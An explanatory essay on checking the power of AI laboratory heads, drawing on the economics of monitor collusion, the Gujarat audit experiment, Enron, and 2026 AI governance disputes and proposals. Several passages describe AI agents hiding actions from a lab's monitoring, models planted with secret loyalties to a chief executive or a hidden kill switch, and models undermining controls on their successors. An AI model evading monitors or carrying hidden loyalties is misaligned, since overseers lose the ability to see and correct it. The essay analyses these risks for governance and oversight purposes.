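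The scheme needs supervisors who cannot talk to each other and are unlikely to work together again, and it needs evidence that will show who lied. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest it for the American tax service, whose secrecy rules keep outsiders away from tax returns. The service has a large staff, so it could pair strangers. But few people can evaluate a frontier AI model, and any two of them may well know each other.

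### Pay that nobody else knows

An agent who wants to bribe a monitor has to guess how large a bribe the monitor will accept. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) asked whether an authority could make this guess harder by randomizing the monitor's reward and keeping it secret.

Suppose a factory manager gains 40 by breaking a rule and loses 100 if the monitor reports it. If everyone knows that a report earns the monitor 25, the manager pays the monitor 25 to stay silent and keeps 15. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile only when the known reward reaches 40.

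Now the authority secretly promises 40 to four in ten monitors and nothing to the rest. If the manager offers almost nothing, he has a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, which on average wipes out his gain. Every monitor would accept an offer of 40, but that would use up the gain. Any offer in between leaves him worse off on average. This removes the temptation with an average reward of 16 instead of 40, and spreading the rewards over many amounts would lower the average to about 9.

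The monitors must be unable to prove what the authority has promised them. Otherwise, a monitor promised 40 would show the manager proof to get a bribe of 40. The manager could then assume that any monitor who showed no proof would accept a small bribe, and bribes would cost him only 16 on average.

Ortner and Chassang also found that random pay is not always best. Some monitors are more honest than others, and a manager may already be unsure which ones are. Whether random pay helps depends on the form of that existing uncertainty, which the authority cannot observe directly. They propose a way to judge a random pay policy from monitors' reports, even when nobody can verify the reports.

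*Scotch Poker* (2023), a set of slides on a similar scheme, extends the idea to competition between monitors. Each monitor receives hidden incentives, somewhat as players receive cards, so even a go-between trying to arrange bribes would struggle to predict the result. The slides present the scheme mainly as a starting point. Inspectors already use simpler kinds of secrecy, such as visits at random times.

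### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these ideas together on factories. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average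 and could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
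| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges usually returned within a couple of weeks and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so none of these plants could become their clients. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, to compare auditors' reports with the true readings there.

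Under the old rules, 29 per cent of reports falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would draw little attention. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, at roughly 6 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The researchers compared each firm with itself and found more honest reporting under the new rules, which changed who paid the auditors. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the improvement.

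The plants then polluted less, because the regulator was willing to act on honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, as one would expect, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

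Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes worked only in combination. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. One whose readings were checked but who depended on plants for work would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Paying for accuracy seems to have had an effect of its own, though the evidence for that is not experimental.

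The researchers who ran the experiment were also unusually independent. They raised the money, drew the auditors' names and had no business with the plants. A permanent scheme would need someone else to do this for decades, and the plants would have a strong incentive to win that person's favor. The same problem could arise with whoever pays the evaluators of AI models.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

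Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, had far more to lose than any firm in Gujarat. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and it had approved Enron's accounts since 1985. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, partly through partnerships that its finance chief ran.

Enron did not need to bribe its auditor, Andersen. In 2000 it openly paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it.

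Andersen had an internal check, a group that advised its auditors on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a member of the group, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off the Enron account. This resembles a chief replacing the second person in a two-person rule.

The other large accounting firms also checked Andersen, since the firms reviewed one another every three years. Shortly after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, based on a review that had not covered the Enron audit. Critics pointed out that no large firm had ever failed another's review, and a firm that failed another could expect the same treatment when its own turn came. The nuclear operators in INPO also reviewed one another, but each stood to pay for an accident at another's plant, whereas Andersen's rivals gained its clients.

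Colluding can appeal to an individual overseer even when it would badly harm the organisation they work for. Andersen's reputation was worth more to it than Enron, whose fees were well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, spent nearly all his time on that client, and losing it would have hurt him far more than it would have hurt the firm.

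Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its 85,000 staff.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a body to inspect and punish auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now make the choice.

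One scandal isn't enough to tell us how often auditors give in, but studies of credit rating agencies, which grade the safety of bonds, also suggest that overseers give in to the companies that pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business to lose.

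### Collusion without a bribe

A supervisor may protect a contractor out of affection, without being bribed. Suppose the ministry's supervisor is the contractor's friend and cares a quarter as much about his losses as about her own. He would lose 40 if she exposed him, which would hurt her as much as losing 10 herself, so she needs a reward of more than 10 to report him. Secret random pay works by disrupting negotiations over a bribe, so it doesn't help when nobody negotiates. The supervisor may not even notice that she is biased. Duflo and colleagues mention work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial, however hard they try.

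Tirole expected supervisors to side with the people below them more often than with those above. The agent usually knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether she has kept an unspoken bargain, but the principal rarely can. Senior people also tend to move on sooner. If the person being overseen stays longest, as a laboratory's founder may, the overseers' longest relationship is with that person.

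A common enemy can also unite overseers with the people they oversee. Tirole's examples are a colonel who covers for his regiment when reporting to the high command, and the American Department of Defense, which usually sided with its contractors before Congress. Evaluators who fear that a rival country will build a dangerous AI first might likewise hesitate to publish a finding that would delay their own country's laboratory. Adding more evaluators who share that fear would help little.

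Rotating overseers shortens the relationships in which collusion can develop. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink, officials who met a new briber each round took less in bribes than officials who kept the same one. China requires the individual partners who sign a company's audit to rotate, and Clive Lennox and colleagues found that auditors there corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A departing partner has a reason to fix problems because someone else will soon read the files.

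Rotation achieves less when the person under watch picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors was in force when 29 per cent of reports were false, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Random assignment therefore looks like the more important change, though the experiment did not test it alone. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress in 2002 to make companies change their auditing firm regularly, but Congress required only that the partners in charge change. Rotation also brings in newcomers, who know less. Tirole observed that outside consultants are nearly immune to secret favours but often see only part of what insiders see.

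Insiders are therefore valuable informers, especially about other people's deals. Aubert and colleagues (2006) point out that companies in a price-fixing cartel have to agree on who sells how much and check that everyone complies, which leaves evidence an employee can hand over. They also consider paying informers, because lower fines for companies that confess may not be enough to break up a cartel.

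An informer also needs protection from revenge. Suppose a headquarters investigates a factory whenever its inspector complains and never otherwise. The manager can then infer from an investigation that the inspector complained, and the threat of retaliation keeps the inspector quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that headquarters has to make investigations a less reliable sign of a complaint. If inspectors complain at 10 factories in 100, and headquarters investigates 8 of those and 18 of the others, a manager under investigation can infer only about a 31 per cent chance that the inspector complained. They recommend first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making investigations any more revealing than before.

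Their argument is theoretical, but other research shows that informers risk a great deal and respond strongly to money. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed about 17 per cent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where a federal law often gives informers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the prospect of payment led to more baseless lawsuits.

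## Would placing the government above AI laboratories solve the problem?

Congress can reward health-care informers because the government can sue a fraudulent company, demand its records and seize its assets if it refuses to pay. Even a founder who can outvote all the other shareholders must obey a court order. No auditor, trustee or rival has comparable power over the head of an AI laboratory.

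A government also has some better motives than an owner. It normally holds no shares in a laboratory, so it does not profit directly from an early release. The owners in the earlier example gained from a risky release because most of the damage would fall on other people. A government answers to many of those people because voters can dismiss its leaders. Judges can also annul its orders.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards.

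### The government as the leader to fear

A government can also do more harm than any other overseer, because it already commands an army. Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" warns about heads of state and officials as well as company heads, and Davidson thought a coup by a head of state was more plausible than one by a company head.

A dispute with Anthropic shows what a government may want from a laboratory. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A ruler who hoped to govern without the cooperation of soldiers or citizens would want AI for both purposes.

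According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

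The government had a serious argument. Nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a private veto over an army would itself need oversight. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. But the penalties went much further than changing suppliers, and in August the court ruled them unlawful retaliation for criticism.

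The courts restrained the president, but not consistently. The judge suspended the penalties in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined for the time being to halt the supply-chain label in a separate case, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

A president can also weaken checks inside a company. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip maker Nvidia on 12 November, when its board was reportedly preparing to remove him over a security scandal. He got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

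### One central project or several

A government could go beyond supervision and merge the leading laboratories into a single project, an idea Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined in a 2024 essay for Forethought. A merger would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety, but it might speed up the race with China. It might improve security, but the single project would also be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several projects, they can expose one another, and their customers and staff can go elsewhere.

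Under the earlier assumptions about chiefs, a merger would make an attempt to seize power less likely, but an attempt would be more likely to succeed without rivals to resist it. If each of five chiefs has a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one is about 41 per cent. With one project and one equally dangerous head, it is 10 per cent. If the head of a lone project would always succeed, five projects are safer only when the rivals and everyone else defeat about four attempts in five. People who disagree about a merger may therefore be disagreeing about how well rivals could resist.

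In Forethought's story, Reeves runs the only American project, and nobody outside it can detect the loyalty he has planted. Several projects would offer little more protection if one president could command them all through contracts and emergency powers.

### The White House accord

At the end of 2026 the United States relied mainly on promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a one-page document with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor to assess it. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make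 sure the company fixes any problems.

The board committee can give orders, but only inside the company, and its independence depends on who elects the board. At Meta, that is largely Zuckerberg. The auditor can only report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

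No official can enforce the accord as law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) observes that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, which might help someone suing a company for carelessness. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its members at will.

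The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, asks companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". This leaves another gap, because a model trained to obey the chief executive ahead of the law would be behaving as the chief executive intended.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre

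On 4 October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Clayton has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the force is considering whether to require reports of AI incidents.

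The force cannot command a laboratory or block a release. But its four leaders have considerable powers in their own departments, and the president can dismiss all of them. Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that the government used to justify its penalties against Anthropic.

The government's specialists in testing AI models work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.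 The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This reply has some merit, because a neglected agency with a tiny budget has little influence to lose, and the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary. But the centre cannot block a model, so its influence depends on people learning what it finds, and it has stopped publishing its reports.

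### The power the government has already used

In June 2026 the government showed that it could block a model without any new AI law. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

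Export-control laws govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called applying them to the mere use of a model unprecedented. The administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

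The order may have been a sensible response to dangerous hacking abilities. But the government did not publish it, so outsiders could not check the reasons. Anthropic could have sued, but a company that depends on an official's goodwill for its next release has reason not to. The department could use the same power to protect the public or to punish a company for criticising the president.

### Anthropic's draft bill

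In October Politico reported that Anthropic had privately offered members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed the draft, and its spokesperson said it represented the "sensible policies" proposed in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each laboratory and its frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack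 or a model escaping its developer's control.

Press accounts of the confidential draft give no limit on how long a suspension could last. In its framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them, but did not propose a length.

Commerce and the judge must both agree to block a decision. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, if honest, a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real danger. Both would then act in about 66 per cent of cases of real danger, compared with 81 per cent for a single blocker. The risk of abuse would rise from 0.019 to about 0.034, but they would wrongly stop only about 0.25 per cent of sound decisions instead of 5 per cent.

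The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. After the events of February and June, Anthropic has good reason to want this, and so does anyone who fears a vindictive president. But if the president and a laboratory chief were allies, Commerce could choose not to go to court, and no other federal official could suspend the laboratory's models.

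The reported draft would override some state laws on publishing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. The framework recommended that Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures the framework proposed. It also suggested letting the agency seek a ban on further releases when an evaluator had been denied enough time or access, whereas the draft allows a suspension only for an imminent catastrophe. The framework recommended considering a common fund to pay evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The draft lets laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. In Gujarat, auditors whose fees did not depend on their findings still had a reason to please the plants they audited, which could hire someone else next time.

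The draft bill would do little about a secret loyalty. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive has not escaped its developer's control, so it would fall outside the listed dangers unless it was also likely to cause a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. Gold reported that the leak put the company on the defensive (*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026).

Two other bills would give the government more direct power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured tests, so it would probably not cover a laboratory head's private use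 of an unreleased model. The House FRONTIER Act would let the government stop risky releases. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding obligations in three areas, but an outline from November would keep state laws that protect the public better.

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress while Trump remains president. They can investigate how he uses his power over AI laboratories, which a Congress led by his own party had less reason to do. They lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto, so a law limiting that power would need many Republican votes.

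### Europe and the American states

The European Commission has had stronger formal powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It needs no judge's permission beforehand, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

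The EU's Court of Justice can annul these decisions and cancel the fines, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Commission has no army or police force, so taking control of it would not give anyone the means to seize a state. But its reach is limited because the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. The head of an American laboratory could withdraw a model from sale there and keep using it at home.

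American states have chosen lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Since the start of 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but cannot use the law to stop a release.

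State officials answer to different voters from the president, so they could act if the federal government failed to. If a state attorney general could take the same evidence to a different judge, and the two routes failed independently, the risk of abuse in the calculation above would fall from 0.034 to about 0.012, and wrong stops would rise only to about 0.5 per cent. This favours federal rules that set a minimum and let states add to them.

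The table shows what each arrangement lets its holder do to a laboratory.

| Arrangement | Kind of power | Who checks the holder |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None for the government; command for the board committee, inside the company | Whoever elects the board |
| Super Intelligence Force | None, it advises | The president |
| Federal testing centre | None, it tests and reports | The president, and Congress through the budget |
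| Export controls, as used in June | Block | The president, and courts if the company sues |
| Defense Production Act, as threatened in February | Command | Courts and Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Block, with a judge's consent | Higher courts if Commerce acts, mainly the president if it does not |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Block | The president, courts and Congress |
| European Commission | Block, and command over safety measures | The Court of Justice and the European Parliament |
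| California, New York and Illinois laws | Neither; duties to disclose, with audits in Illinois | State courts and voters |
| One central government project | Command | The president, and anyone who can still check the president |

### An international body

An international body could watch governments as well as companies. It could also reassure each country that its rivals were slowing down too, which no national regulator can do. If its members were rivals, no single leader could easily capture it.

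The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, a United Nations authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous atomic activities worldwide, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected America's allies to dominate the authority.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much less power. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they cannot close a reactor. Its board of member states can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate built this way could report on laboratories in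 the United States and China, but either government could block any penalty.

A laboratory owned jointly by several governments would have the power to give orders. Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964, as a model for developing AI together. The United States began with about 61 per cent of Intelsat, and a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. Member governments would oversee such a laboratory, but its largest member might control it during the early years, when a lead in AI could matter most.

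Inspectors need oversight too. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. An inspector inside an AI laboratory would see secrets worth far more to a rival than the Iraqi military's. Governments might therefore let inspectors confirm only a few facts, such as how many chips a data centre is running. Inspectors could then tell whether a country was building a more powerful model than it had agreed to, but not whom the model obeyed.

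## What would mutual checks on the head of an AI laboratory look like?

Counting chips from outside a laboratory cannot show whom its models obey. People who can read the training data and question the staff have a better chance of finding out. Several proposals would put such people inside the laboratories, or use the power that customers, suppliers and staff already have, without placing anyone above all the rest. To compare these proposals, it helps to ask what the checker can see and block, and who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker.

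In 2025 few companies had promised anyone much power of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies promised only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and it was not clear who could make or veto the final decision.

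These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it writes down. But the companies could have promised more without new research. A company that copied the best governance practices of each of its peers would have scored 75 per cent in that area, against a median of 20.

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues still found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The closest exception is the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can halt a release, but the foundation controls the company.

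### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss the damage a model can do inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. They also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as the risk that its monitoring doesn't cover every copy of the model.

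In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They have kept these promises to different degrees.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings. It can make METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. So far only METR has this status. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's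 three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI decides in advance which employees the team may interview. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone else who approaches it. None of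 the evaluators can read the staff's Slack messages.

This restriction matters most if the chief is the problem. An engineer reporting an improper order would know that the company would hear about the conversation. If the engineer spoke anyway, the team could publish the account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team found independent proof. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that Apollo may at least reveal when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

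Under the other agreements, METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and may choose what to look for. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators may ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

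Evaluators cannot block anything at either company. Each company chose its own evaluators, and no law obliges either of them to continue.

Even a short visit can find serious faults. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. They found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The company says it has fixed the faults in the safeguards it has in use, but the researchers had not verified this.

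A small team can examine only part of a laboratory's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up.

### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Anthropic's evaluators lack three advantages of bank supervisors. A bank does not control its supervisors' pay, supervisors can escalate if the bank ignores a warning, and they can ultimately issue an order the bank must obey.

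The proposed supervisor would lead an independent team inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund supported by all the participating laboratories. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body outside the laboratory, with a time limit at each stage. If the concern was still unresolved, the supervisor could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside an isolated test environment. The laboratory could not dismiss the supervisor.

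Most of the difficulty would then lie with the independent body. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could supply more than a fifth of its money, so at least five laboratories or investors would have to join. The proposal reserves seats for particular expertise but does not settle who would fill them. The body would judge laboratories' written answers about who holds control and would not inspect models. With one seat for AI safety research, it might struggle to decide whether a particular training run was dangerous.

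Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is no final checker, so they rely on public disclosure to keep this body honest. It would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and the supervisor would have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop something.

The arrangement would begin as a contract, which a laboratory could leave when a stop threatened years of work. To discourage this, cloud providers, insurers and investors could refuse to deal with a laboratory that had no supervisor. The stops would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect these measures to keep willing laboratories in the arrangement, and think it would take a law to bind the others.

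### Shared access, audits and several suppliers

Forethought also wants to prevent any one group from having much better AI than everyone else. It proposes making most capabilities public and sharing the dangerous ones with enough people that nobody has them alone. Staff and auditors would get the systems that do AI research, and the defenders of critical computer networks would get hacking tools first. If advice on political strategy was too dangerous to publish, it would go to all the main parties.

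Sharing is risky because each recipient could misuse or leak what they receive. If ten people hold a dangerous tool and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is nearly 10 per cent. Forethought therefore wants several parties to monitor how people use these systems.

Forethought would give independent auditors access to a model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code, so that they could look for secret loyalties. In an experiment it cites, researchers hid an objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could read the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. Real plotters would try harder to hide the evidence, but the experiment suggests that what auditors can find depends heavily on their access.

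Buying from several suppliers protects the customer even if an audit fails. Suppose an army buys a third of its systems from each of three laboratories. A hidden loyalty planted by one laboratory's head would affect only a third of the systems, and the others could monitor those for strange behaviour. Forethought warns that this protection disappears if all three suppliers used the same laboratory's AI to build their products.

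Some of these measures could reduce one danger while increasing another. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar gave the example of a well-meaning company that might plant a hidden loyalty so that it could switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. Audits for secret loyalties would remove this safeguard along with the dangerous loyalties. A company could instead write the limit openly into its contract, but the American government's reaction to Anthropic's two restrictions shows how doing so can harm the company.

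### Rivals, cloud providers and employees

Rival laboratories can't veto one another's decisions, but they can prevent a monopoly. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that Google's best new model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's scored 62 and Anthropic's 65. Anyone planning to overpower everyone else with AI would therefore have faced opponents with similar AI, unless an unreleased model was far ahead. Rivals might also stop competing. Hadshar fears that AI could one day enforce permanent agreements, which would let a few powerful groups divide control among themselves.

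A cloud provider could cut off a laboratory's computing within hours. It can see how many chips are busy but has little reason to know what a model is learning. It also depends on the laboratory for revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and few suppliers would risk losing a customer of that size over a suspicion. Google develops its own models and runs its own data centres, so it is both the provider and the laboratory. Forethought would discourage laboratories from designing their own chips, partly for this reason.

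Employees can see more, and they can refuse to do the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every major decision to carry the name of the person who made it and any objection raised beforehand, though only the supervisor would know who had objected. They compare this to the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line without fear of punishment. Forethought recommends secure ways to report wrongdoing and keeping people in charge of each stage of training even after AI could do all the work. But the chief hires and pays the staff and can dismiss them, and during OpenAI's 2023 crisis they protected the chief.

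### AI that refuses its own maker

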